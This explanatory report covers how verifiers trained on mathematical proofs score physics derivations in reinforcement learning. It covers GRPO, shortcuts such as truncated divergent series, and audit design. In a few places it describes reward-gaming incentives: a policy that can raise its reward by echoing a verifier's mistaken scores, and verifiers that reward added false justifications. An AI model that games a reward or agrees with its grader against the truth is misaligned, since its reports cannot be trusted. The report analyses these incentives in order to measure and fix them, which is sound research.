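# Verifiers trained on mathematical proofs that reject valid physics steps, and what this does to reinforcement learning

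## How a verifier's judgment of a derivation becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning improves a language model's reasoning by scoring many of its solutions to a problem and updating the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and physics, a second model now often does the scoring. It reads the whole solution and judges whether the reasoning holds, by standards it may have picked up from mathematical proofs. For example, a model might compute the ground-state energy of a slightly anharmonic oscillator by expanding in a small coupling and keeping the first two terms. Physics textbooks use the same method, and the result is close to the true value. If a verifier trained on proofs marks the derivation wrong because nothing in it shows that the series converges (in fact it diverges), the next update may make a correct and standard method rarer. The harm from one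 such rejection depends on the steps between the verdict and the update.

### From verdict to update

Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because they treat it as a probability distribution over the derivations it may write for a given problem. Training moves probability from some derivations to others. A *verifier* is any model or program whose judgment of a derivation serves as the reward, the number that training is meant to raise.

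The simplest verifier checks only the final answer and gives an *outcome reward*. In a typical example from *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026), the policy earns a positive reward when its answer is within 5% of the value that a physics simulator recorded, and zero otherwise. A truncated series passes this test if it keeps enough terms, but some incorrect physics passes too. In one of the paper's examples, a block slides on a movable wedge, and a weak model can treat the two as a single body and still match the simulator's value. Outcome rewards also don't work for tasks that ask for a derivation or proof of a stated result, which is a large part of why developers turned to verifiers that check the reasoning.

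A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a value model, which estimates the chance of still reaching the right answer from the current step. The distinction matters in physics because a truncation that reliably leads to the right energy would score well with a value model, even if a mathematician would reject it. A PRM is supposed to judge the step itself, so it needs a standard for what counts as correct. Early PRMs took that standard from people. For the PRM800K data of 2023, human annotators marked individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. For many later PRMs, developers labeled steps automatically by finishing each partial solution several times and counting the correct answers. Because these labels depend on whether a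 step leads to the right answer, PRMs trained on them share some of a value model's leniency toward steps a mathematician might reject.

Training usually needs one number per derivation, so someone has to decide how the step scores combine. When Zhang and colleagues used PRMs to pick the best of eight solutions, they multiplied the scores. Under that rule ten steps at 0.95 give about 0.60, and the same derivation with one step marked down to 0.1 gives about 0.06. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, trained small models on physics with a different rule: the position of the first error divided by the number of steps plus one, with a full reward if the judge finds no error. An objection to step 3 of a ten-step derivation leaves a reward of 0.27, and an objection to step 9 leaves 0.82. Approximations often come early in a physics derivation, where this rule makes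 a mistaken objection most expensive. (Their judge, GPT-4o, compares each solution with a reference solution, which should protect any approximation that the reference also makes.)

Here, a *critic* is a verifier that writes out any apparent errors before it gives a verdict. In reinforcement learning, the older meaning of the word is a learned value model that supplies a baseline for the updates. Training methods described in papers as "critic-free" are those without such a value model.

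One such method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or *GRPO*. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the procedure. For each problem the policy writes a group of G solutions, the verifier assigns them rewards r₁ to r_G, and each solution receives an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of a solution with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one. The advantage depends on the solution's reward relative to the others in its group, not on the absolute reward. Suppose a correct derivation with a truncated series gets half marks. If the other three solutions in its group score 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.625, the advantage is about −0.3, and the derivation becomes less likely.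 If the other three all score 0, the same derivation has an advantage of about +1.7 and becomes more likely. A verifier's severity therefore does harm when the group also contains a solution that avoids the disputed step.

The advantage also applies equally to every token of the solution. When the verifier objects to one line, training therefore makes the correct setup and algebra around it less likely as well. Training can distinguish the part that caused the penalty from the rest only over many samples.

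When all solutions in a group score the same, the group produces no gradient. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, counted such groups in a physics training run with eight solutions per problem. They made up 29.9% of groups under an outcome reward alone, and 9.3% when the reward also included a checker's graded scores. A verifier that rejected every truncated series would likewise produce no gradient on a problem where every sampled solution truncates one.

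Most training setups penalize the model for drifting from its state before reinforcement learning. The reason, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is that a policy trained too hard against a reward model can end up producing nonsense that still scores highly. The penalty slows good and bad changes alike and carries no information about which of the verifier's verdicts were mistaken.

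### False alarms and missed errors

A verifier can reject valid work or accept flawed work, and the literature has no consistent names for these two errors. In error detection, a "positive" is a step that the verifier flags as wrong. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) follows this convention, so a false positive there is a sound step that the verifier flagged. In work on noisy rewards, and in much of proof grading, a "positive" is a solution that passes. *DeepSeekMath-V2* uses the term this way when it reports high false-positive rates, meaning that models often call flawed proofs valid.

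"False positive" has opposite meanings in the two groups of papers, so from here on this report uses *false alarm* for a valid step or derivation marked as wrong, and *missed error* for a wrong one marked as valid. Papers on noisy rewards usually call a false alarm a false negative.

### How a verifier comes to expect a proof

The best-documented example of a proof-trained verifier used as a reward comes from *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a language model write and repeatedly refine proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample. The experts gave a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, with every logical step clearly justified, 0.5 if the overall logic was sound but it omitted details or contained minor errors, and 0 if it had a fatal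 error or a critical gap. The researchers then trained the verifier, a critic in the sense above, on these scores. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's, so it received 0.5 if it gave a score of 1 to a proof that an expert had rated 0.5.

The rubric also requires a solution to prove any result it cites from a paper, and a solution that does not can "definitely not" score 1. This makes sense for an olympiad, where a contestant could otherwise cite a paper that solves the problem. But physicists routinely rely on established results, and a derivation that cites a reference for standard perturbation theory without proving it would lose marks even if the verifier accepted the series. The rubric was not written for truncated series, and it does not specify whether the truncation would count as an omitted detail (0.5) or a critical gap (0).

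Shao and colleagues next used the verifier's proof score as a reward to train the proof-writing model, or policy, with GRPO. The policy's instructions include the verifier's rubric, and the proof score makes up 76% of the final reward. The other 24% depends on the policy's assessment of its own proof, and is highest when the policy's score matches the verifier's and the verifier confirms that the problems the policy reports really exist. The policy can therefore gain by agreeing with the verifier even when the verifier wrongly marks down a proof. For example, if the verifier gives a sound derivation 0.5, the policy's reward can reach 0.62 if it also rates itself 0.5, but at most 0.50 if it rates itself 1.

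Strictness can also come from the choice of training examples, even if no one wrote it into a rubric. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier on university-level proofs and tested it on 94 unseen proofs. The base model accepted 76.1% of the valid ones. After reinforcement learning against expert judgments, it accepted 66.1%. The researchers then added expert labels for the proofs that verifiers had been most uncertain about. Most of these proofs turned out to be flawed, and acceptance of valid proofs fell to 56.8%. Over the same three stages, the share of invalid proofs caught rose from 51.6% to 79.8%, so a developer who tracked only that number would have seen steady progress. Adding about 1,200 repaired, valid proofs raised acceptance of valid proofs to 81.4%.

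The last stage of the pipeline runs the verifier eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it. If the runs erred independently, a valid proof with an 81.4% chance of passing each run would pass all eight about 19% of the time. The measured figure was 79.4%. So the verifier seems to reject the same valid proofs repeatedly, while most valid proofs pass every time. The test set is small, but this is the pattern one would expect if the verifier rejects particular kinds of step. Such errors are worse for training than random ones, which average out over many samples.

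Over-strictness also appears in general-purpose models not trained as proof graders. On the full benchmark of 888 proofs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid proofs. Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of those rejections to excessive severity, meaning that the model had treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as real errors. Most of the models tested were instead too lenient. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but caught only 37.9% of the invalid ones. A lenient verifier makes a poor reward for proofs, so developers are under steady pressure to choose or train a strict one.

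Instructions can produce the same effect without any training. The verifier prompt in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, tells the model to reject when in doubt, and adds that an uncertain step is "never given the benefit of the doubt for looking routine or standard". That verifier guides a proof search and does not supply a training reward. But looking "routine or standard" is roughly why a physicist accepts a truncated series, and a developer who reused such a prompt for physics rewards would be telling the verifier to ignore that reason.

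A verifier may also reject valid steps because it doesn't know a field's conventions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an agent that accepts a proof only after verifying every step. On a set of 21 research-grade proofs, it failed to verify three valid ones. The paper attributes all three failures to the underlying model not knowing field conventions that give certain objects certain properties by default. Three cases are a small sample, and all come from mathematics. Physicists leave more of their assumptions unstated than mathematicians do, so the problem is probably worse for physics derivations.

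### What kind of evidence exists

No one appears to have published a training run that varies how often a proof-trained verifier rejects valid physics steps and measures the effect on the policy. The case for concern rests on calculation and on experiments in three related settings, namely mathematics, question answering, and rubric-based training, where a judge model scores a response on a list of written criteria.

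Some physics training already rewards the reasoning. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026), for instance, describes GRPO with a reward that adds rubric scores for the physical setup and the calculation to the usual score for the final answer. The run by Yang, Liu and colleagues comes closest to a direct test because they measured their checker's mistakes, although the checker is not based on proofs. It translates a derivation into code and tests the code against physical relations drawn from a library of 147 templates. Among derivations that had the right answer and ran successfully, it rejected 4.9% outright and gave partial credit to another 5.4%. Its rate of missed errors was 15.8%. The 4.9% probably understates how often the whole system rejects valid derivations, since it excludes those whose code failed to run. Such failures alone gave 11.8% of all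 solutions in the run a zero on this part of the reward.

One of their false alarms resembles the truncated series case. A solution to a problem about a gas cycle wrote the first law of thermodynamics using the work done *on* the gas, while the checker required the work done *by* the gas. Both conventions are correct, and the solution used its own consistently, but it failed four of nine tests and received 0.56 on this part of the reward. Training against such a checker favours one sign convention, which is harmless to the physics. If a checker penalised truncated series in the same way, training would favour derivations without perturbation theory. Yang, Liu and colleagues reported their error rates but did not vary them, so their run cannot show how strong that pressure would have to be before a policy stopped using a method.

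## Deciding which physics shortcuts a verifier should accept

A rejection is a false alarm only if the rejected step was valid, so auditors need a standard of validity before they can count false alarms. The gas-cycle solution was easy to judge because both sign conventions are correct. A truncated divergent series is harder. It is a *physics shortcut*, a step that physicists accept in practice although it has no proof, or no clear definition, by the standards of mathematics. Shortcuts generally work under some *validity condition*, such as a small coupling, and can fail badly outside it. An auditor who accepts every shortcut will therefore miss real errors, but requiring a proof each time would count standard physics as wrong.

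### Rigor in mathematics and rigor in physics

One option is for the verifier to use the mathematical standard of rigor. On a common view, a mathematical proof is rigorous if someone could routinely translate it into a formal proof. Blum, Rickles and Thébault (2026) argue in *That Damned Equation. Rigour, Credit Attribution, and the Wheeler-DeWitt Equation 1962-1967* that this notion of rigor, which they call exogenous, describes physics poorly. They say theoretical physics has endogenous norms about which derivations and mathematical objects are legitimate. These norms serve calculation and clear concepts. They are often unwritten, differ between research communities, and change over time.

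The Dirac delta function is the easiest case for both notions. It is zero everywhere except at one point, yet its integral is one, which is impossible for an ordinary function. John von Neumann complained of its "self-contradictory properties" in his textbook on quantum mechanics. Physicists used it anyway, and around 1950 Laurent Schwartz's theory of distributions gave it an exact meaning. This example alone might suggest that a shortcut is acceptable if mathematicians can make it rigorous later.

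The path integral fits that idea less well. It expresses a quantum amplitude as a sum over every possible history of a system, but the measure theory behind ordinary integrals doesn't work on the infinite-dimensional space of histories. Richard Feynman still used it to compute the Lamb shift, a small splitting between energy levels of hydrogen. According to Blum and colleagues, that calculation satisfied physicists. Mathematical physicists spent decades repairing the mathematics, largely for their own purposes.

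The Wheeler-DeWitt equation, a proposed Schrödinger equation for the geometry of space, is still ill-defined more than half a century after Bryce DeWitt published it in 1967. It followed almost trivially from a formula that Asher Peres had published in 1962, so Blum and colleagues went through letters and notebooks to find out what DeWitt and John Wheeler got the credit for. In May 1964 Wheeler wrote that he had equations but no solutions, and didn't understand which questions to ask. In June DeWitt sent him a long letter with an inner product, the rule that turns wave functions into probabilities. Wheeler's notes from their meeting at an airport in August include the inner product but not the equation. DeWitt's rule was not mathematically sound, since it can give negative "probabilities", but it let people begin to calculate.

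This is persuasive as history, but it leaves a gap as a standard for a verifier, because it explains why physicists accepted the equation and not whether the equation is right, and no foreseeable experiment can test it. Unwritten local norms also make a poor rubric. For example, DeWitt multiplied the operators in his equation in one order, and by 1972 Charles Misner was arguing for another. But the imported standard has a worse problem, because it makes the delta function an error in 1930 and valid twenty years later, although no calculation that used it had changed.

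### The case for labels and the case for formal proof

In 1993, Jaffe and Quinn's *Theoretical Mathematics* proposed letting mathematicians publish unproved results if they labeled them, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show". Jaffe and Quinn worried mainly that readers would be unable to tell which parts of the literature were reliable. In one of their cautionary tales, two respected mathematicians announced in 1973 that they had established phase transitions in relativistic quantum field theory, but no proof appeared. Jaffe and two co-workers, who had been working on the same problem, eventually proved the result in two ways, and a couple of years later the mathematicians who had made the announcement retracted it.

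Jaffe and Quinn also criticized a rule of thumb then common among mathematicians, that anything using functional integrals (which include path integrals) must be speculative. The rule penalizes even the solid uses. A verifier that fails a derivation just because it uses a path integral is applying the same rule.

The mathematician Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, agreed with Jaffe and Quinn that authors should separate proof from heuristic argument, but found their proposal authoritarian. He wrote that mathematics would have been poorer if such a view had prevailed when Leonhard Euler was using wildly divergent series. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, answered that they had not been addressing physicists doing physics, where a style that harms mathematics may be entirely appropriate. Their article therefore doesn't justify failing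 a physics derivation because it lacks a proof. Labels still matter in physics, though, because a derivation with "≈" or "for small g" claims less than one with "=", and a verifier should judge the claim actually made.

Glimm, another respondent, took the stricter view that work crossing two fields should meet the standards of both. Taken literally, that would exclude most of the shortcuts below. He also mentioned the practice in computational mathematics of testing a result by reproducing it with another method, which is easier to adopt.

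*Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for applying mathematical rigor to physics. It proves that the simplest quantum field theory in four dimensions, one whose particles do not interact, satisfies a standard set of axioms. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The team had first defined the field's covariance, which measures how the field's values at two points are related, as the Fourier transform of 1/(k² + m²). All physicists do this, and the team "did not give it a second thought". A mathematician who joined the project noticed that the integral converges only conditionally, so its value depends on how one takes the limit. The team switched to an equivalent formula with a Bessel function and began checking integrals for absolute convergence. The physicists' formula gives the same function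 when handled in the usual way, so the flaw in the definition did not affect the physics.

Strict checking can also catch mistakes that matter. Douglas and colleagues cite a long-standing disagreement between theory and experiment over the muon's magnetism, which turned out to involve a wrong sign convention. But they concede that present-day mathematics can't yet handle theories as central as four-dimensional Yang-Mills theory, which underlies the strong nuclear force. A verifier that accepted only what mathematicians can prove today would have to reject much of particle physics. For such theories, Douglas and colleagues suggest writing down physicists' working assumptions as axioms and seeing what follows. This suggests that one way to repair a verifier is to use machine-checked derivations with declared physics postulates.

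### A divergent series at two values of the coupling

The integral below has a definite value for every positive g, which makes it possible to see exactly when truncating a divergent series works.

$$I(g) = \int_0^\infty \frac{e^{-t}}{1+gt}\,dt$$

A physicist who wants the value for small g expands 1/(1 + gt) as 1 − gt + g²t² − … and integrates term by term. Since the integral of tⁿe⁻ᵗ is n!, the result is

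$$I(g) \sim \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} (-1)^n\, n!\, g^n = 1 - g + 2g^2 - 6g^3 + 24g^4 - \dots$$

The factorial eventually outgrows any power of g, so the series diverges for every g above zero. Someone reading the derivation as a proof would object that the expansion of 1/(1 + gt) converges only when t is below 1/g, while the integral runs to infinity, and that nothing justifies exchanging the infinite sum with the integral.

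The same problem affects the anharmonic oscillator. In the usual toy version, the integrand contains e raised to −λx⁴, whose expansion in λ converges for every x, so the fault must lie in exchanging the sum and the integral. *On the Divergence of Perturbation Theory. Steps Towards a Convergent Series* identifies this error using Lebesgue's dominated convergence theorem, which permits the exchange if a single integrable function bounds all the partial sums. But *Convergent perturbative series via finite path integral limits* (2025) shows two cases where the exchange works. Expanding the quadratic part of the exponent instead of the quartic part gives a convergent series with the right sum. Cutting the integral off at a large finite value of x makes even the original expansion converge, to a number that approaches the true value as the cutoff grows.

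A physicist who truncates the series never needs the infinite sum. For any number of terms there is an exact identity:

$$\frac{1}{1+gt} = \sum_{n=0}^{N} (-gt)^n + \frac{(-gt)^{N+1}}{1+gt}$$

After we multiply by e⁻ᵗ and integrate, the last term contributes at most (N+1)! gᴺ⁺¹ in size, because 1 + gt is never below 1. This bound is the size of the first term that the physicist left out. This is a complete proof that the error is smaller than the first omitted term for every positive g, though how useful the bound is depends on g.

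| Terms kept through order | Sum at g = 0.1 | First omitted term (size) | Sum at g = 1 | First omitted term (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.006 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.914 | 0.0024 | −4 | 24 |
| 4 | 0.9164 | 0.0012 | 20 | 120 |
| True value | 0.9156 | | 0.596 | |

At g = 0.1, the sum through order 4 is off by 0.0008, which is less than the first omitted term, 0.0012. Adding terms improves the sum until about order 9 or 10, where the terms are smallest, at 0.00036. After that they grow, and the order-25 term is larger than 1. At g = 1, the first omitted term still bounds the error, but the bound is useless because after order 4 it is 120. A verifier can't judge this step from its algebraic form, since the same line is sound at g = 0.1 and wrong at g = 1.

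Between the two, the answer depends on the accuracy required. At g = 0.2 the smallest term is 0.038, and the best truncated sum misses the true value of 0.852 by about 2%. That is accurate enough for a reward that accepts answers within 5%, as in the simulator-based training described earlier, but not for a problem that requires three digits. The coefficients can still be useful at large coupling. The Padé approximant (1 + 5g + 2g²)/(1 + 6g + 6g²) has the same expansion through order 4, and at g = 1 it gives 0.615, about 3% above the true value, while the plain sum gives 20. A verifier should not reject this approximant merely because the series diverges.

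Most real problems come with neither an exact value nor a proven error bound. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a set of 57 problems from undergraduate to research level, describes how physicists instead use the next order of the expansion to estimate the error. They leave the allowed range of the coupling g unstated because everyone in the field knows that a value like 1000 is too large. The error estimate can mislead because some effects, such as those of instantons (field configurations associated with quantum tunneling), contribute exactly zero at every order but can still matter. For example, every term in the expansion of e⁻¹ᐟᵍ is zero, since all the function's derivatives vanish as g approaches zero from above.

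### Seven more shortcuts

Delta functions are safe inside an integral when multiplied by something smooth, but multiplying them by something that isn't smooth can lead to contradictions. Let θ be the step function, which is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so its derivative is δ. Since θ² = θ, differentiating both sides gives 2θδ = δ, so θδ = δ/2. But θ³ = θ as well, and differentiating that gives θδ = δ/3. Products of this kind appear in quantum field theory whenever fields are multiplied at the same point. Dirac regarded the usual methods of handling them as ad hoc and prone to inconsistency, and Blum and colleagues report that he largely abandoned quantum gravity when he saw that he would need those methods there.

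Fubini's theorem allows two integrals to be exchanged if they converge absolutely, but physicists seldom check this. They trust that the integrand falls off quickly, or they insert a cutoff and remove it at the end. This can give a wrong answer. For example, the integral of (x² − y²)/(x² + y²)² over the unit square is π/4 when integrated over y first and −π/4 when integrated over x first. The order of limits can also have physical meaning. In a model of a finite magnet, the magnetization vanishes at any temperature when the external field is switched off. If the magnet becomes infinitely large before the field is switched off, some magnetization remains below the critical temperature.

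A saddle-point estimate replaces an integral by the contribution from around the peak of its integrand. A proof needs a bound on the rest and, if the integral is over complex numbers, a reason why the path may pass through the peak. Physicists instead rely on a large parameter that makes the peak sharp. This method gives Stirling's formula for n!, which is 8% too low at n = 1 and 0.8% too low at n = 10. The estimate breaks down if the peak is flat, because the formula then divides by zero. It also breaks down if the calculation ignores a second peak of similar height, which can appear at a phase transition.

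When physicists integrate by parts, they often drop the boundary term, saying that fields vanish at infinity. This works only if the fields vanish fast enough, and some don't. The electric field of a charge falls as 1/r², while the area of a surrounding sphere grows as r², so the surface term is the same at every distance and equals the total charge (up to a constant). Dropping it would imply that the total charge is zero. In general relativity, as late as 1963, Wheeler was telling students that physicists had only recently understood which data to hold fixed at the boundary.

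Wick rotation replaces time t with an imaginary quantity −iτ, which turns the rapidly oscillating integrals of quantum theory into damped ones that are far easier to compute. A mathematician would check that the integrand has no singularities in the region the rotated path sweeps through, because each one adds a contribution, and that the distant ends of the path contribute nothing. For ordinary field theories, physicists can cite the Osterwalder-Schrader reconstruction theorem, which gives conditions for recovering the real-time quantum theory from the rotated one, but Douglas and colleagues say it isn't completely clear that the current axioms are both necessary and sufficient for this. With gravity, the rotated integrals can grow without limit instead of being damped, and there may be no natural way to perform the rotation in a spacetime that changes with time.

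Regularization looks worst to a proof reader. Zeta regularization assigns the value −1/12 to the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + …, which plainly diverges. Physicists rely on the fact that the infinite part drops out of anything they can measure. For a one-dimensional field between two reflecting walls a distance *a* apart, a smooth cutoff of length δ gives the vacuum energy

$$E(a) = \frac{a}{2\pi\delta^2} - \frac{\pi}{24a}$$

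in units where ħ and c equal 1, plus terms that vanish with δ. The first term becomes infinite as δ shrinks, but it is proportional to *a*, and the space outside the walls loses exactly as much energy as the gap gains. The force between the walls comes only from the second term, which is also what zeta regularization gives. Dimensional regularization works in a similar spirit. It evaluates an integral as a function of the number of dimensions and then lets that number approach four. It needs care with quantities that exist only in four dimensions, such as the matrix γ₅ that distinguishes left-handed from right-handed particles. The most obvious way of extending γ₅ to other dimensions loses the chiral anomaly, a real effect that largely determines how fast the neutral pion decays.

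The replica trick averages the logarithm of a partition function Z over random disorder. Averaging powers of Z is easier, so physicists compute the average of Zⁿ for whole numbers n, treat the result as a formula valid for any n, and take

$$\ln Z = \lim_{n \to 0} \frac{Z^n - 1}{n}$$

Values at whole numbers do not determine a function in between. Adding sin(πn) leaves those values unchanged but changes the slope at n = 0, which is the answer. Physicists compare the result with computations instead of proving it. For example, Schülke (2016), in *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems*, used the replica method to predict where recovering a signal from indirect measurements becomes easy, hard or impossible, and compared the predictions with the performance of algorithms. The best-known failure came from assuming that all the replicas behave alike. For the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick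 model, in which every pair of spins interacts with random strength, that assumption gives a negative entropy at low temperature, which is impossible for spins that only point up or down. Giorgio Parisi found the correct formula by dropping the assumption, and mathematicians proved the formula more than twenty years later.

### An unjustified expansion that resembles a shortcut

A verifier that learns to tolerate all this may also tolerate real mistakes written in the same style. Chung and colleagues give a good example. The problem asks for a cubic polynomial in b that approximates

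$$I(b) = \int_b^1 \left( \frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{x} - \frac{\pi\, \mathrm{erfc}(1/\sqrt{x})\, e^{1/x}}{x^{3/2} + x^{5/2}} \right) dx$$

to 90% accuracy or better for b between 0 and 1. The reference solution expands the integrand around x = 1 and obtains 1.546 at b = 0, where the numerical value is 1.652. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, expanded around x = 0 instead and assumed that b was small. They then needed the value of the whole integral from 0 to 1, and got it by setting b = 1 in their small-b formula. Carried out without slips, this gives about 3.10, nearly twice the true value.

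Chung and colleagues fault the models for the substitution and for expanding around a point where the series has zero radius of convergence. Only the first objection separates this case from accepted physics. They also note that perturbation theory, one of the most popular techniques in theoretical physics, often has a zero radius of convergence. For the part of the integral between 0 and 0.1, the models' expansion gives 0.248 and the next term is about 0.0005, so for small b the expansion is as good as the sum at g = 0.1. A verifier trained only on the comment about convergence would correctly reject the models' solution here, but it would also reject perturbation theory elsewhere.

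Checking the final answer is also unreliable. In some attempts, o3-mini gave I(0) as π/2, about 1.571, without deriving it, and could not prove it when asked. That number is closer to the true value than the reference solution's, and it would pass an answer check at b = 0 with a 10% tolerance.

Truncation can also fail when the parameter is small. In another of the paper's examples, the second-order terms cancel exactly and the leading real term is fourth order in k. In most attempts, the models expanded one factor only to second order, on the false assumption that the answer had to appear there. Here k is small, as required, but the calculation must also keep every term up to the order of the result.

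### A rule for accepting a shortcut

A verifier should accept a shortcut when its validity condition holds to the accuracy the problem requires and the result can be checked independently. Both are necessary. A numerical check alone would have accepted π/2 even with no valid reasoning behind it, and the usual condition for a series, that the next term is small, can hold even when the series misses an instanton's contribution. The table gives a condition and a possible check for each of the eight shortcuts.

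| Shortcut | Condition | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Delta function | It stands inside an integral, against a smooth function | Use a narrow Gaussian instead and shrink its width |
| Exchanged limits, sums or integrals | Absolute convergence, or a cutoff whose form does not affect the result | Evaluate both orders numerically |
| Truncated asymptotic series | First omitted term below the required accuracy, with no cancellation among the terms kept | Compute the exact quantity numerically at one value of the coupling |
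| Saddle-point estimate | A large parameter and one dominant peak that is not flat | Integrate numerically at a moderate value of the parameter |
| Dropped boundary term | Fields fall off faster than the surface grows | Solve the problem in a finite box and enlarge the box |
| Wick rotation | No singularities in the region swept, no contribution from the ends of the path | Compare with a real-time calculation in a solvable case |
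| Dimensional or zeta regularization | The infinite part cancels from the measured quantity | Repeat the calculation with a smooth cutoff |
| Replica trick | The assumed symmetry between replicas is stable | Simulate a finite system |

The derivation need not state the condition if the problem already settles it. When a problem specifies g = 0.1, a physicist would not write "for small g", and a verifier should not deduct marks for leaving it out. If the problem leaves g as a symbol, the answer holds only for small g, and failing to say so is an omission. If the condition fails, the step is an error even if the final number matches. If the condition seems to hold but nobody can check it, the verdict should be "undecided", and an auditor should count such steps separately from valid and invalid ones.

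Some cases stay undecided because physicists themselves disagree. The clearest is the gravitational path integral, a sum over all possible geometries of spacetime that calculations in quantum gravity use constantly. Yet Douglas and colleagues point out that its measure has no rigorous definition, and that even the space of geometries is poorly understood. Wick rotation in gravity inherits these problems. The Wheeler-DeWitt equation is still in textbooks, though DeWitt himself said it belonged in "the dustbin of history", mainly because he preferred another approach to quantum gravity. Physicists also use several prescriptions for γ₅ in dimensional regularization, and a derivation that mixes two of them can go wrong even though each is acceptable by itself. In all these cases a verifier can still judge whether the later steps follow from the starting assumption, as long as the derivation states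 that assumption.

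## Measuring how often a verifier rejects valid physics steps

To measure how often a verifier rejects valid derivations, an auditor needs valid derivations that the verifier accepted as well as those it rejected. Rereading only the rejected derivations can reveal mistakes but not how often they happen. Someone also has to determine which derivations are valid before the verifier sees them. An auditor interested in physics shortcuts will probably have to write a test set for this purpose.

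### Four versions of one derivation

The test should keep the physics fixed and vary what surrounds the disputed step. Take a particle in the potential V₀(x² − 1)², which has one well at x = 1 and another at x = −1, at a temperature where the barrier between them is 20 times the thermal energy. A problem confines the particle to the right-hand well and asks for its configuration integral to within 5%:

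$$Z = \int_0^\infty e^{-20(x^2-1)^2}\,dx$$

A saddle-point estimate keeps only the quadratic term of the exponent around x = 1 and gives √(π/80), or about 0.198. The true value is 0.200, so the step is valid. The auditor then writes four versions.

| Version | What the derivation contains | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "Expanding to second order about x = 1, Z ≈ 0.198" | Valid |
| True condition stated | The same line, plus "the barrier is 20 times the thermal energy, so nearly all the weight lies in one narrow peak" | Valid |
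| False justification | The same line, plus "the potential is exactly quadratic near x = 1, so the estimate is exact" | Flag the added sentence, although the number is right |
| Misapplied | The bare line again, but the problem now lets the particle occupy both wells | Invalid, because the answer is half the true value |

The bare version counts as valid because the problem already gives the height of the barrier. If a verifier rejects it but accepts the version with the condition, the model in training can pass by adding one true sentence. If it rejects both, it is rejecting the method itself, and the model can only pass by using another method. A verifier that scores the false justification above the bare line rewards the appearance of rigor. The misapplied version is included to catch a verifier that accepts everything, which would never raise a false alarm. Auditors should report missed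 errors on the last two versions separately, since accepting a false remark next to a correct number is a smaller failure than accepting a wrong number.

The misapplied versions should resemble mistakes that models make. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol applied a center-of-mass argument to the fragments' landing points. The argument holds only if the fragments land at the same moment, which the problem did not guarantee. The model made this mistake in all four attempts.

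The layout of a solution can reveal whether it contains an error. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) planted errors in worked medical physics calculations, and the flawed worksheets were often shorter than the correct ones because leaving out a factor also removed the line that computed it. A verifier could do well on such a test by counting lines. To reduce this risk in the four-version set, the auditor can add a neutral sentence to the shorter versions.

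Physicists from the relevant subfield then label each item valid, invalid or undecided, without knowing which version they have or how the verifier judged it. No one should see two versions of the same derivation, since comparing them would reveal the edit. With two labels per item, this takes eight physicists. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) labeled university-level proofs in much the same way, with two experts per problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements.

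An audit's physicists will still disagree sometimes. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade competition proofs from 0 to 7. Pairs of experts who graded the same proof came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. An audit should report how often its physicists agree, because their disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure the verifier's error rate.

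Some cases will also need the "undecided" label. Nusrat's questions on radiation shielding left out a factor for how often the beam points in a given direction. The reference answers set it to 1, following an equation in the governing report, but the report's worked examples at one angle use 1/4. In seven of the apparent false alarms on these questions, the proposed value was exactly the one that 1/4 gives. Four of the seven concerned that same angle, so it seems unfair to count those four as false alarms.

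The verifier has to run with the same prompt, cutoff and reference material as in training. When Ma and colleagues gave a grader built on OpenAI's o3 a stricter instruction, the average score it gave fell from almost exactly the experts' level to 0.3 points below it. If the verifier writes out its objections, the auditor should also sort the false alarms by reason, because demanding a proof is excess rigor, while an objection based on the verifier's own arithmetic mistake has a different cause and needs a different fix.

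### How many derivations an audit needs

For each kind of shortcut, the false-alarm rate is the share of valid versions that the verifier rejects, and the missed-error rate is the share of invalid versions that it accepts. Both rates need confidence intervals, and Nusrat uses exact binomial intervals because they remain reliable when the counts are small. If a verifier rejects none of 20 valid saddle-point estimates, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate still extends up to 17%. If it rejects none of 50, the interval extends up to 7%, and if it rejects 5 of 100, the interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%.

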